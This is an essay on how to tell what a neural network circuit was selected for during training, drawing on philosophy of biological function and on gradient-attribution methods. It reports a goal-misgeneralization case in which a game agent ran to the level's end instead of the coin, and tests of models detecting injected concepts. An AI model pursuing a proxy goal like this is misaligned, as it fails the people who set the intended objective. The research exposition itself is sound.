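# Reconstructing what a neural network circuit was selected for from its training history

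## Two senses of function and why the difference matters for a self-monitoring circuit

The function of a part can mean either what the part now contributes to a larger system or the effect that explains why the part is there. For a heart these are the same, so people rarely need to separate them. For the internal parts of an artificial neural network they may differ, and experiments on a finished network provide evidence only about present contribution. The difference matters a good deal for parts that monitor the network itself, for instance by signalling that an answer is probably wrong, because their present behaviour does not establish that they are there *in order to* monitor.

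### How a network comes to have parts

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers. In a language model, the input numbers represent a piece of text, and the output gives a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The program computes this output through many layers of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a large model has billions of them.

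Nobody types the weights in. Engineers start from random values, run the network on examples and compute the loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. For every weight they then work out how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly, and they move the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

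This is gradient descent, and a training run repeats the step many times on fresh examples. A training pressure is a push on the weights from an identifiable source, such as one term of the loss, one kind of example or a penalty on large weights. During a run, engineers save occasional copies of all the weights, called checkpoints, which can provide a record of how the network changed.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states that "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." The people who train them typically do not know how the resulting networks perform their tasks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by looking for circuits, sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. They find circuits largely by intervening on the network's activity. Ablation removes a part's activity, or resets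 it to a reference value, to see what changes. Patching copies a part's activity from one run into another to see whether an effect transfers too.

The reasoning comes from the study of brain damage. If damage to region A impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to region B does the reverse, the two regions probably do different jobs. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists circuits that researchers have found by using causal interventions of this kind on language models, including one that identifies the indirect object of a sentence and one that answers multiple-choice questions.

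Researchers in this field usually use "function" to mean what a component does now. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains a component's functional role as what causes it to activate, what happens after it activates, or preferably both. Even this present role is hard to determine, because other parts of a network can partly compensate for an ablated one, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that the same intervention effect may fit several accounts of what a component does.

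Ablation also has a limit that better techniques would not remove. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that silencing a neuron tests a network that was trained with that neuron present, so the result cannot show whether the network needed to learn the neuron's behaviour.

### The heart's pumping and its noise

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Nearly everyone agrees that only the pumping is its function, but they disagree about what makes it the function.

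Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, gives an account of what is called causal-role function, which depends on what a part contributes to a system and not on the part's history. On this account, we explain a capacity of a whole system, such as the circulatory system's capacity to carry food, oxygen and wastes around the body, by the simpler capacities of its parts and the way those parts are organised. A part's function is the capacity that the explanation cites. More formally, *x* functions as a φ in a system *s*, relative to an analysis *A* of *s*'s capacity to ψ, if and only if *x* can φ in *s* and *A* adequately accounts for *s*'s capacity to ψ in part by citing *x*'s capacity to φ.

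Because Cummins defines functions relative to an analysis, throbbing might seem to count as a function of the heart in an explanation of the mammalian circulatory system's characteristic noise, since every statement in that explanation is true. Cummins replies that the value of such an analysis is a matter of degree. An analysis is worth having when the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity being explained and different in kind from it, and when the organisation of the parts explains much of that capacity. Explaining a noise as the sum of other noises barely meets these conditions. But if some psychological capacity depended on a regular thump in the chest, Cummins would accept calling the heart a noise-maker in that context.

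Cummins denied that a function explains why a natural part exists. Suppose a stone fragment falls from a ruined building into a mosaic and sticks upright, and local people tell the time by its shadow for centuries. The fragment works as a sundial, but it is not there because it casts a shadow. On his view, what hearts do is likewise causally irrelevant to why they are there, so it cannot explain their presence.

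The rival tradition denies this. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z when Z results from X being there and X is there because it does Z. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, this definition counts too many things as functions. For example, suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current flow and persists because it does, so by Wright's definition the grip's function is to conduct electricity.

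Later versions exclude such cases by requiring a history of selection. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defends a definition first published in 1984, on which an item has a function roughly when it is a copy of earlier items that performed that function, and exists because they did. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) defines the function of a biological trait as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Requiring a history of selection also answers the complaint about causal irrelevance. Today's hearts exist partly because ancestral hearts pumped, not because those hearts thumped or because today's hearts pump. A part's selected function is an effect that explains, through past selection, why the part exists or why it stayed.

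Which theory is better depends on what one wants from it. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) sets three demands on a theory of function. The theory should separate functions from lucky accidents. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only the breathing is a function. The theory should also make sense of cases where biologists cite a function to explain why a trait is there, as when they propose that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Finally, it should allow for malfunction, since a broken arm still has functions it can no longer perform.

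Selected function meets all three demands. Causal-role function has the most trouble with malfunction, because Cummins requires that whatever functions as a pump be capable of pumping. Millikan's counterexample is a diseased heart that cannot pump, even though pumping is still what it is for. Cummins never accepted the demand to explain why a part is present, so he would not see failing to meet it as a problem.

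Garson, like many defenders of selected functions, thinks that biologists use the word "function" in both senses. It seems right to accept both for neural networks too. The two senses correspond to different questions, and researchers go wrong when they run an experiment suited to one question and report the result as an answer to the other.

### Traits that come along for the ride

History alone is not precise enough, because selection carries along traits it does not select for. Elliott Sober illustrated this in 1984 with a child's toy, described in Luque's *From Toys to Games* (2016). The toy has four platforms with holes that get narrower from top to bottom. Balls of several sizes and colours start at the top, and when someone shakes the toy, only the smallest balls, which also happen to be the green ones, reach the bottom. There has been selection *of* green balls but selection *for*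 smallness, because the balls got through due to their size.

The balls at the bottom are both small and green, so inspecting them can't tell us which property they were selected for. We have to look at the holes, which let balls through by size. Similarly, a circuit in a network may have a dozen effects, of which perhaps one lowered the loss and so shaped the weights. An effect that played no part in the circuit's formation or retention is a by-product, even if someone later finds it useful.

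Luque objects to the toy because it suggests that selection always works by removing things. In Luque's version, blue and red balls of equal size fill a screen. Each generation, blue balls make two copies of themselves and red balls make one. After seven generations there are 547 blue balls and 53 red. No ball has disappeared, but there has been selection for colour and none for size, so the distinction doesn't depend on a filter. Luque's version does require copying, and a network in training does not obviously copy its circuits. Garson would accept differential retention within a population instead, and gradient descent may not amount to that either. But the distinction between selection for and selection of still applies to a network as long as one effect of a circuit lowered the loss and so shaped its weights, while other effects came along with it.

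### How far back to look

Feathers may have first spread because they kept animals warm, and only later helped them fly. The electric organs that some eels use to stun prey may have begun as organs for sensing prey. If the original selection determines a trait's function, a feather's function could be insulation, whatever else feathers have done since. That view would also make flight the function of an emu's wings, because selection favoured its ancestors' wings for flight, but no biologist thinks that an emu's wings are for flying.

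Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths concluded in the early 1990s that only recent selection determines a part's function. *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (Schwartz, 1999) describes their "modern history" view in detail. On Godfrey-Smith's version, a part has the function F if parts of its kind exist now partly because earlier ones succeeded under recent selection by doing F. Usually this selection maintains the part by removing variants that do F badly.

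A circuit's formation is the period when it starts to work, and its persistence is the later period when further training keeps, moves or removes it. A language model is typically trained first to predict text and later in other ways, for example on pairs of answers where people preferred one. A circuit that registers uncertainty might form in the first stage because it helps to predict hesitant prose, and then persist because the later stage penalises confident mistakes. On the modern-history view, its function would now be to prevent confident mistakes.

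Schwartz doubts that recent selection is as easy to find as the view requires. A useful trait may persist because there are no variants for selection to remove, or because selection maintains it for some other effect. Biologists expected the gene Syk to matter for B cells, a part of the immune system, and bred mice without it to confirm this. Most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because the gene also helps build blood vessels. Selection may therefore be maintaining Syk for that effect, regardless of what the gene does for immunity.

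Schwartz proposes splitting the requirement in two. Selection must have favoured the trait for doing F at some time, perhaps long ago, and the trait must recently have contributed to survival and reproduction by doing F.

Both of Schwartz's worries carry over to networks. Later training can leave a circuit unchanged just because none of the later examples produces a gradient that would change it. Under a strict modern history account, the circuit then has no function, while under Schwartz's account it keeps its old function as long as it still helps. Anyone who claims that training selected a circuit for some effect therefore needs to say when that selection happened, and evidence about why the circuit formed does not necessarily explain why it persisted.

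### Two networks with the same weights

A self-monitoring circuit has an output that depends on some state or output of the network it belongs to, and that affects how the network handles that state or output. Examples would include a circuit that flags the network's own errors and one that detects when an experimenter has planted a concept in the network's internal activity.

This definition is deliberately broad. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets a stricter requirement for introspection in the strong sense, which is that the system must have representations *about* its other representations. The paper describes a hypothetical rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal state passes a threshold. The rule could detect tampering reliably, but the paper argues that it would not monitor the state as such. Under the broad definition,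 the rule does count as self-monitoring, provided that the rest of the system uses the message. Whether the rule is *for* catching tampering or only for registering large numbers is a separate question.

Suppose engineers train a network on arithmetic questions, and the loss includes a penalty for each wrong answer the network gives without a warning. A circuit forms that reads the network's internal state and attaches warnings to answers. We will call this network the error-trained network.

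Other engineers train another network, the novelty-trained network, with no such term in its loss. Their loss rewards a warning on any kind of question that is rare in the training data. The rare questions happen to be mostly the ones the network gets wrong, and by an extraordinary coincidence training stops at exactly the same weights.

The result of an ablation depends on the weights, the input and what the experimenter does, and all three are the same for both networks. Removing the circuit from either network therefore removes the same warnings from the same answers. Patching and any other experiment on the finished networks also give matching results. Relative to any given analysis, the two circuits have the same causal-role functions, but their selected functions differ. One circuit is there because it flagged errors, and the other because it flagged unfamiliar questions and, as a by-product,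 errors.

The difference matters when judging whether the circuit is working properly. If both networks get a common kind of question wrong and neither circuit gives a warning, the circuit in the error-trained network has failed, but the one in the novelty-trained network has worked correctly because the question was familiar. If both networks answer a rare question correctly and both circuits give a warning, the warning is a false alarm in the error-trained network but correct in the novelty-trained one.

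Millikan discusses a similar case, in which scattered molecules come together by accident into an exact double of a living person. The thing in the double's chest circulates blood, but by Millikan's definition that is not its function, because it doesn't have the right sort of history. Likewise, weights from a random number generator would have no selected functions, even if they were identical to the error-trained network's. A copy of the error-trained network's file on another computer would inherit the network's functions on Millikan's account, because it reproduces something whose parts had functions and has those parts because of what they did.

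### Is the difference idle?

Millikan grants that many people find the opposite obvious and think that if a thing has a function, its exact double must have the same one. An objector can add that no test on the two finished networks could tell them apart, and ask why the supposed difference matters. Bigelow and Pargetter, in a 1987 survey of theories of function, describe an assumption behind the view that there are no functions, which is that any real function would have to be a currently existing, causally active property. Selected function would not count as real under this assumption, because it is neither current nor causally active.

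Part of this is correct. Someone who had a network's weights and could work out its output for every input could not predict its behavior any better by learning its training history. The history would not help them forecast the effects of further training either, because identical networks that go through identical further training end up identical. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, concedes that selected functions lack the relevant causal efficacy but argues that they can still play a significant part in explaining how bodies and brains operate.

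Besides predicting what a circuit will do, people want to know why it is there and whether it is malfunctioning. Explaining why it is there means identifying past causes, which can differ even when the results look the same. Frost and a hammer can leave identical cracks in two walls, but the explanation for each crack is still different. Judging whether the circuit is malfunctioning requires a standard it can fail to meet, so the standard can't simply be whatever the circuit does now.

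The objector can reply that engineers have their own standard for malfunction. They want warnings on wrong answers, and both silent circuits failed to give them. This is fair, but it is a standard for the product. It leaves open whether training shaped a circuit to give these warnings and the circuit missed a case, or whether training never shaped it for that job.

Millikan has another reply, which works less well for networks than for animals. The reply is that in the actual world nothing as intricate as a living body comes about by accident, so present complexity is as good a sign of function as red litmus paper is of acid. Even if that is right, complexity shows only that a part has some selected function, and the dispute about the two networks is over which function it is. Training history also helps in practice, because nobody can test every input. If errors and unfamiliar questions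 have occurred together in every test so far, knowing which of them training rewarded the circuit for detecting is at least a clue to what the circuit will do when only one occurs.

### What the monitor represents

The difference matters more for theories of consciousness on which a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself, in a suitable way, as being in that state. David Armstrong and William Lycan modelled this self-representation on perception, as a kind of inner sense, and David Rosenthal modelled it on thought. Whether a network could satisfy such a theory depends on what its monitor represents.

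*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses "representation" for an internal component whose function is to carry information and so to drive appropriate behaviour, and it leaves open what determines a representation's content. Teleological theories, one family of answers, make content depend on function, and their defenders usually mean selected function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these defenders tend to accept that two physically identical creatures can differ in what their mental states refer to.

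On the teleological theory, the monitors in the two matched networks would represent different things. The monitor in the error-trained network would represent that the network's own answer is wrong, while the one in the novelty-trained network would represent that the question is of an unfamiliar kind. Because the second monitor represents only the question, it would lack the self-representation that higher-order theories require. A philosopher who ties content to present causal relations would treat the two networks alike. But anyone who accepts both the higher-order theory and the teleological one would need the training history to tell the networks apart in this respect, because no experiment on the finished weights could do so.

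## What would show that a circuit was selected for an effect

Two networks with the same weights can have circuits with different selected functions, so evidence about selected function has to come from training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to natural selection and proposes that the function of a configuration of weights is its role in minimising the loss. This is a reasonable start but too coarse, because it does not identify which of a circuit's effects lowered the loss, or on which examples.

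Training leaves much better records than evolution does. Engineers who keep the training data, its order and enough checkpoints can recompute an update and trace each part of it to its source.

### Splitting an update by source

In a hypothetical network that answers questions about people, one part produces a signal when a name is unfamiliar, and a single weight links that signal to declining to answer. The weight starts at 0, so at first the signal does nothing. As the weight grows, an unfamiliar name makes the network more likely to decline.

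Three sources push on this weight. On unanswerable questions declining is correct, so their loss falls as the weight grows. Their gradients over three steps are −2, −1.5 and −1, and they shrink because the network already declines more often. Some answerable questions contain unusual names too, and declining those is a mistake, so answerable questions give a gradient of +0.5 at each step. Finally, the engineers use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, whose gradient here is 0.1 times the weight. The step size is 0.1, and each source moves the weight by −0.1 times its gradient:

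| Step | Weight before | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions | Weight decay | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.20 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.150 | +0.15 | −0.05 | −0.0015 | 0.2485 |
| 3 | 0.2485 | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.0025 | 0.296 |
| Total | | +0.45 | −0.15 | −0.004 | 0.296 |

The link's weight ends near 0.296. Unanswerable questions contributed about +0.45, answerable questions −0.15 and decay −0.004. The link therefore came from training on the unanswerable questions, while training on the answerable ones weakened it.

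A real circuit has many weights, but the split works in the same way. Let g₁, g₂ and so on be the gradients from the different sources, each one a list with a slope for every weight, and let η be the step size. Under plain gradient descent,

change in weights = −η × (g₁ + g₂ + …)

Function concerns effects, so we also need a number E that measures the effect of interest, such as how much an unfamiliar name raises the chance of declining. For small steps, the change in E is roughly the gradient of E times the change in weights:

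change in E ≈ −η × (∇E · g₁ + ∇E · g₂ + …)

Here ∇E lists how steeply E rises with each weight, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Each term is one source's contribution to the effect. If a source changes many weights without changing E, its term is zero. In the one-weight network, we can measure the effect as how much a signal of strength 1 adds to the network's score for declining. That amount equals the weight, so the table above already describes the effect.

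The result depends on how one groups the sources. Someone who puts all the questions in one group gets a single contribution of +0.30 and learns almost nothing about why the link formed.

A sum of gradient updates fits Garson's theory of selection only loosely. Garson accepts differential retention in place of copying, as when a brain keeps some synapses (the connections between nerve cells) and loses others without reproducing them. Gradient descent has no population of rival circuits. The gradient shows whether a slightly larger or smaller weight would reduce the loss, and the update moves the weight in that direction, so the alternatives are only hypothetical. The tests below require only the weaker condition that a circuit's effect on the loss is what moved its weights.

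### Credit for lowering the loss

We can know what pushed a weight without knowing how far its movement lowered the loss. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to measure this, called loss change allocation. At each training step, each weight's movement is multiplied by the slope of the loss for that weight, measured over the whole training set. The product is negative if the movement lowered the loss and positive if it raised it, and the products for all the weights add up to roughly the total change in loss.

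We can apply the same arithmetic to separate groups of questions. In the first step, the weight rose by 0.15 and the slope of the loss on unanswerable questions was −2, so that loss fell by about 0.3. Over the three steps it fell by about 0.5, while the loss on answerable questions rose by about 0.15. So the unanswerable questions pushed the weight up, and the increase reduced the loss on those same questions.

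These figures slightly overstate how much the circuit reduced the loss. If the same questions come up each time, their slope had already flattened to −1.5 by the end of the first step, and the real fall was closer to 0.26. The error can be much larger in real networks. For one small image classifier, Lan and colleagues found that the simple formula overstated the total fall in loss by a factor of more than forty. They replaced the slope at the start of each step with a weighted average of the slopes at the start, middle and end, which cut the error to 0.27%.

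With the corrected method, they found that learning is very noisy. In an average training step, between 50% and 58% of the weights helped, depending on the network and the optimiser, and the rest mostly hurt. Most weights also switched back and forth between helping and hurting. A single step is therefore very weak evidence of why a circuit is there, and the sum has to cover the whole period in which the circuit formed.

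Lan and colleagues also found that these credits do not reliably predict the effect of freezing a layer. In one image classifier, the first and last layers both moved in ways that raised the loss over training as a whole. Freezing the last layer at its random starting weights improved training, but freezing the first layer did not, because the neighbouring layers then helped less. The credits are measured in a run where every part is changing, so they do not show what would have happened without one of the parts.

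Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, refine the method by applying it to each example separately and tracking movement along chosen directions, each a fixed combination of many weights. This suits circuits better than going weight by weight, because a circuit's weights often change together. They choose directions in which the loss curves sharply, so they add a second-order term to correct for the curvature.

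They tried this on a 9-million-parameter language model that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a one from the previous column, and they wanted to find those digits without labelling them beforehand. They grouped digits by how their losses changed during training, then measured the share of each group that required a carry. The highest share in any group was 51.4% with ordinary loss curves, 79.2% with loss change allocation, and 97.3% with the new method. A skill can evidently form while the overall loss curve shows nothing unusual.

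However, the method leaves out data that matters for questions about selection. Before grouping the digits, Kangaslahti and colleagues discard those whose loss *rose* along the direction in question, on average 2,361 out of 5,000. In the invented network, this would mean discarding the answerable questions on which the new link made performance worse. The researchers also needed measurements every 20 training steps and tested models of at most 40 million parameters. They warn that one of their directions may mix several concepts.

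### Momentum and adaptive optimisers

Engineers seldom use plain gradient descent on large networks. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the updates of most learning algorithms in a common form:

change in weights = M f + b + ξ

The force f is usually the slope of performance. M rescales it, b covers other influences such as momentum, and ξ is noise. The simple split by source assumes that M is a fixed step size and b is zero.

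Momentum means that each update carries over part of the previous ones. Lan and colleagues note that at the common setting of 0.9, an update uses information that is on average nine steps old. In the worked example, the first gradient from the unanswerable questions would add 0.2 to the weight at step one, 0.18 at step two and 0.162 at step three. The total change is still a sum, so it can be divided among the examples by following each gradient's contribution forward from the step where it arose. But a researcher who compares two checkpoints and looks only at the examples seen between them will credit some of the change to the wrong examples.

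Adaptive optimisers such as Adam cause a worse problem, because they divide each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. On its first step, Adam moves a weight by about the step size, regardless of the gradient's size. In the worked example, the weight would rise by 0.1. Splitting this rise in proportion to the gradients credits the unanswerable questions with +0.133 and the answerable ones with −0.033. But without the answerable questions the weight would still rise by 0.1, so they had no effect on this step despite their share. Holding the divisor fixed gives shares that add up, but these no longer show what would have happened without a given source.

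### Unfamiliar names or long questions?

Even a perfect split can leave it unclear which property a circuit was selected for tracking. Suppose the unanswerable questions in the training data were also longer than the others, and the signal labelled "unfamiliar name" responds partly to length. The split shows that training on unanswerable questions built the link, but it can't show whether the circuit was selected for tracking unfamiliarity or length, because the gradients are the same in both cases.

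This problem arises in research on whether models have self-knowledge. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) examines classifiers that use a language model's internal state to predict whether it will answer correctly. Such a classifier may use information about the model, such as whether the model has the relevant fact, but it may also use information about the question. If a model is good at science and poor at history, the classifier can do well just by recognising history questions. It can also learn that yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by guessing.

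Seo and colleagues estimate how well a classifier could do from the question alone and subtract this from its total performance. They conclude that existing methods rely heavily on cues from the question. Length is another plausible cue. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) includes character, word and sentence counts among the 19 question-text features it uses to analyse models' confidence judgements.

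A training set can easily favour the wrong effect. One related data set labels questions as answerable or unanswerable to test self-knowledge, but Seo and colleagues point out that "Do you like to go to the mountains?" counts as unanswerable however much the model knows about mountains. Training a network on those labels would select for recognising a type of question. A circuit formed this way could look like self-monitoring without ever having been useful for monitoring anything about the network.

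The way to separate two properties is to break the correlation between them during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) did this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this behavior. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the training coins over the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent could then handle coins placed anywhere.

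The equivalent test for the circuit that declines questions is to resume training from a checkpoint saved before the link formed, using data in which question length is unrelated to answerability. If the link forms about as fast as before and responds to unfamiliar names in short questions, its formation did not depend on length. A second run should keep the difference in length but make unfamiliar names equally common in answerable and unanswerable questions. If the link forms only in the second run, length was probably responsible.

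The speed at which a circuit forms matters because a network can learn to rely on a different cue when one is removed. Without length as a cue, it might learn to use names instead, even if the original circuit formed because of length. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) deleted or duplicated up to 10% of the training examples, chosen for their estimated influence on particular attention heads in small language models. This delayed or sped up the formation of the heads, but all the models eventually reached similar scores. Someone who looked only at the end of training would have concluded that the examples hardly mattered.

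Without retraining, a researcher can shorten the unanswerable questions, keep the names the same, and recompute the gradients at the old checkpoint. If the first gradient stays close to −2, length was contributing little to it at that point in training. But this check covers only one checkpoint, and the network might have developed differently over thousands of steps on the shortened questions.

### Fodor's objection

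If two properties always occur together in training, which one was a circuit selected for? The philosopher Jerry Fodor used a question like this to attack the theory of natural selection. In *Against Darwinism*, he imagines frogs that snap at flies in a place where the small black dots in the air are generally flies. A frog that snaps at black dots catches just as many flies as one that snaps at flies, which raises the question of whether the frogs were selected to snap at flies or at black dots.

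Fodor thinks that saying frogs were selected for snapping at flies, rather than at dots, makes a claim about other circumstances. If most of the dots had been pellets, selection would not have favoured the frogs that snapped at them. Something has to make such a claim true. When Fodor's grandmother breeds zinnias for market, her intentions make it true that she selects for price, even if the flowers that sell best also have the most elaborate roots. Natural selection has no intentions. General laws about which traits win could make such a claim true instead, but Fodor argues that there aren't any, because whether a trait helps depends so much on the circumstances.

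CoinRun suggests that engineers' intentions do not settle which behaviour a neural network was selected for. The engineers wanted an agent that went for the coin and rewarded nothing else, but they got one that ran to the right. Their intentions determined what the reward was given for, and the updates then strengthened whatever behaviour earned it.

Sober (2008) gives a better reply in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, arguing that "selection for" is a causal notion. There is selection for a trait when having it *causes* organisms to survive and reproduce better, and even when two traits occur together, only one of them may cause this. Fodor accepts that in Sober's sorting toy, the holes determine which property the balls are selected for. Sober asks why there shouldn't be mechanisms in nature that do the same.

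Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, adds that biologists can find the cause by experiment. They could muffle a heart while letting it pump, or stop it from pumping while keeping the noise. If two genes always occur together, biologists can disable each one separately and then both.

Replying to critics of their book *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini agree that one of two linked traits can be the cause of success and that scientists can discover which. But they argue that natural selection cannot distinguish the two, because it involves no experiments and responds only to correlations between traits and fitness, which are the same for both traits. They also think Sober's definition makes the theory empty, because if "selected for" just means "caused success", then being selected for cannot explain why a trait caused success.

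The critics have conceded most of what matters for reconstructing a circuit's history. Finding out what caused the loss to fall in a particular run requires neither a general law of selection nor that gradient descent can tell one effect from another. The charge that such explanations are empty doesn't apply either, because the cause and the thing it explains occur at different times. The link's effect on the loss at step two helps explain why the link is stronger at step three.

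A network may separately represent properties that always occur together in its training data. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well, so something about the network or the training method must have favoured colour. Perhaps colour produced a stronger signal early in training. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the signal that passes through it, so if the network has separate signals for unfamiliarity and length, and the length signal is half as strong, the weight on length will at first grow half as fast.

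Controlled training also improves on what biologists can do. A biologist who muffles a living heart has to draw inferences about ancestral hearts, whereas a researcher with a checkpoint can restart training from the ancestral network itself and change only the length of the questions. Chen and colleagues reran parts of training in this way, changing only the chosen examples and keeping the original settings, data order and random seeds.

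Fodor's worry still partly applies. "The name is unfamiliar" and "the network retrieves nothing stored under this name" may coincide in every training run that anyone could construct. It seems best to accept that selected functions are indeterminate at that level of detail. Evidence can support a claim that a circuit was selected for one property *rather than* another only to the extent that the available methods can separate the two.

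### Five rival histories

Length is only one alternative explanation. A circuit that makes a network decline questions about unfamiliar names could have at least five kinds of history:

- **Selected for the effect.** Declining on unfamiliar names lowered the loss, and this strengthened the circuit.
- **Selected for a correlated effect.** Declining on long questions lowered the loss, and unfamiliar names tended to come with them.
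- **By-product of another circuit.** Training strengthened some other circuit that shares weights with this one. Sober describes two biological parallels. One gene may have two effects of which only one is useful, and a useless gene may spread because it sits next to a useful one on the chromosome.
- **Kept by a simplicity pressure.** Several circuits could do the job, and a pressure towards simpler solutions, perhaps from weight decay, removed the more complicated ones.
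- **Left over.** The circuit comes from the random initial weights or from an earlier stage of training, and nothing has since removed it.

These histories can combine, but they make different predictions:

| History | Checkpoints | Attribution to sources | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for the effect | The effect grows while it lowers the loss | Questions with unfamiliar names strengthen it, whatever their length | It still forms when length no longer predicts the right answer, and forms more slowly without unfamiliar names |
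| Selected for a correlated effect | Same as above | Long questions strengthen it, including the few with familiar names | It follows length when length and unfamiliarity come apart |
| By-product of another circuit | It appears with or after the other circuit, and removing its effect alone never raises the loss | The examples that strengthen it are those on which the *other* circuit helps | Preventing the other circuit prevents this one too |
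| Kept by a simplicity pressure | It survives while more complicated rivals fade, often after the loss has levelled off | Weight penalties or other general pressures account for the rivals' decline | Its survival depends on the strength of the pressure more than on particular examples |
| Left over | It is already there at the start of the stage and changes little | No source in this stage pushes on it much | Different initial weights, or skipping the earlier stage, remove it |

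Checkpoints alone cannot show whether a circuit was selected for a particular effect or for another effect correlated with it. Attribution can help if the training data contain enough exceptions to the correlation, such as short questions about unfamiliar people. If there are no exceptions, the altered training run is the only remaining test.

The predictions for leftover circuits can also be misread, because a circuit that training is holding in place can look like one that training ignores. Suppose that the weight in the worked example has reached 0.3, and that the unanswerable questions now give a gradient of −0.53, the answerable questions +0.5, and weight decay +0.03. The total is zero, so the weight would not change across a series of checkpoints. Without the unanswerable questions, it would start to fall by about 0.05 per step. A researcher who wants to know why a circuit persists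 must therefore look at each contribution to the gradient separately, because the total can be zero both when several large contributions cancel out and when there are none.

### The joint test

The most demanding prediction combines attribution with ablation. If a circuit was selected for an effect, the examples that strengthened it at a given checkpoint should be the same ones whose loss rises when the circuit is removed at that checkpoint.

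Knowing only which examples strengthened a circuit, or only which examples it helps on, is weak evidence of selection. An example can strengthen a circuit that doesn't help on it, for instance because the circuit shares a weight with another circuit that does. A circuit can also help on examples that had nothing to do with its formation. When the examples that strengthened a circuit match the ones it helps on, we have evidence that it grew *because* it helped.

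In the worked example, the weight is 0.15 at the checkpoint after the first step. Setting it back to 0 raises the loss on unanswerable questions by about 0.26 and lowers the loss on answerable questions by about 0.075. The circuit passes because the loss rises on the questions that pushed the weight up.

Suppose the same link also makes the network's refusals more polite, and that politeness has no effect on the loss. Training on the unanswerable questions strengthened this effect too, because it depends on the same weight. But if we remove the politeness and keep the refusals, the loss doesn't change on any of these questions, so the politeness fails the test, as a by-product should. This works only if the researcher can remove one effect at a time, since deleting the whole link would raise the loss and make the politeness look useful.

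Ablating a circuit is more informative at an early checkpoint than at the end of training. By the end, other parts of the network may depend on the circuit or be able to compensate for its loss, so removing it can do more or less damage than it would have done earlier. Early ablation can still mislead, because two circuits that form together can each compensate for the loss of the other from the start. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence against selection than a passed test is for it.

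A circuit that passes this test may still have been selected for a correlated effect. If long questions and unfamiliar names always occur together, the same examples will strengthen the circuit, and removing it will hurt performance on them, whichever property mattered. To find out which one did, the researcher still has to break the correlation in training.

A circuit can also pass this test too easily. When it consists of one small weight, the loss caused by removing it is roughly the weight times the push that the example gives it, so the two measurements are almost the same. The test becomes informative when the circuit has many weights and shares some of them with other circuits. Even then, researchers should calculate the pushes from the examples the network saw while the circuit was forming, and measure the loss caused by removal on new examples of the same kinds.

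## What experiments on the finished network show

Ablation and patching can show a lot about what a circuit does now. The best-mapped self-monitoring circuit is in Gemma3-27B, an open language model from Google, and helps the model report that a researcher has tampered with its internal activity.

### Concept injection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced the test this work is based on. To get a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents a concept such as bread, Lindsey records a model's activity just after it reads "Tell me about bread" and subtracts its average activity for the same request about other words. Lindsey then tells the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its mind, adds the vector to its activity at one layer, and asks whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. In control trials,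 Lindsey adds no vector.

Adding a bread vector makes a model talk about bread, so it isn't surprising that the model can name the concept. Noticing the injection is harder to explain, because nothing about bread implies that someone put it there. A response therefore counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the injection *before* mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that had already mentioned the concept could infer the injection from its own odd output.

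Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. In one failure, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added that the ocean was calm.

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a model that always answers "yes" will detect every injection. Even a model with no false alarms might appear to detect injections only because injecting any vector makes it more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports this problem in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injection shifted the model towards "yes" just as much on questions like "Is the Moon made of green cheese?" as on the question about injected thoughts.

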